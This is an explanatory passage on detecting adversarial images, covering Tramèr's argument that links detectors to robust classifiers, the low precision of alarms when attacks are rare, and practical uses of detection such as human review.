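Suppose that a classifier and detector together are robust around a photograph x at distance ε. This means that the classifier gets x right without an alarm and that, for every picture within ε of x, the system either gives the right answer or raises an alarm. A new classifier that never raises an alarm could work as follows:

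1. Take an image x′ that an attacker has moved up to ε/2 from x.
2. Search all the pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that does not raise an alarm.
3. Return the original classifier's answer for that picture.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and raises no alarm. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the answer for that picture must be right. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2.

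Tramèr's argument can be used to test claims about detectors. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on clean photographs, its detector raises false alarms on 5% of them, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can cause an undetected mistake on another 5%. The system is then robust on at least 80% of photographs. By Tramèr's argument, a classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist, but the best known one reaches only 71.0%, even under the attacks tried so far. The detector could be a major advance, but it is more likely that the tester used weak attacks. Tramèr examined published detectors this way and found that the results claimed for most of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

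The argument relies on a search over more pictures than any computer could check, so a practical detector might exist even if a practical classifier of matching strength does not. The detector also has to work at twice the classifier's distance, so the two tasks are not equally hard at the same budget. Finally, because the argument concerns the worst possible attack, it does not rule out a detector that stops most of the attacks people actually use.

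### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that works has a problem if few images are adversarial. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks, raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, and one image in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 images:

| | Adversarial | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or 1.9%. In general, if t is the share of attacks caught, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of images that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are right is

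tπ / [tπ + f(1 − π)]

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. Lorenz and colleagues' better detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so about 13% of its alarms would be right even if it caught every attack.

AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported a measure based on the share of alarms that are correct, which does depend on how common they are. The problem is much smaller for ordinary mistakes because they are more common. If a detector with the same 95% and 5% rates were applied to the mistakes of a classifier with a 9% error rate, 65% of its alarms would be correct.

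### Where detection is useful

Whether 1.9% is too low depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking every flagged upload would stop about 53 ordinary uploads for each attack. If people review the flagged images instead, they need to check only 5% of all uploads to find 95% of the attacks. Attacks are about 19 times as common among the flagged images as among uploads in general. Such review can be worthwhile in a content filter, where a delay does little harm and a missed attack may do a lot.

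Detection also helps against attackers who use standard tools and don't know about the detector. A detector trained on PGD images might miss the simple edits in NIST's case study of fraudulent web pages, but the classifier's low confidence had already flagged those images as uncertain.

A service can also watch for the many similar requests that a query-based attack makes, but this does not stop an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and sends it once.

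Another option is to send flagged images to a robust classifier and the rest to an ordinary one. Replacing CoCa, an ordinary classifier, with Liu and colleagues' robust Swin-L for every image would lower clean accuracy by 12.1 points. Using Swin-L only for the 5% of clean images that the detector wrongly flags would lower it by about 0.6 points, if those images are typical. An attacker who can evade the detector would still face only the undefended classifier.
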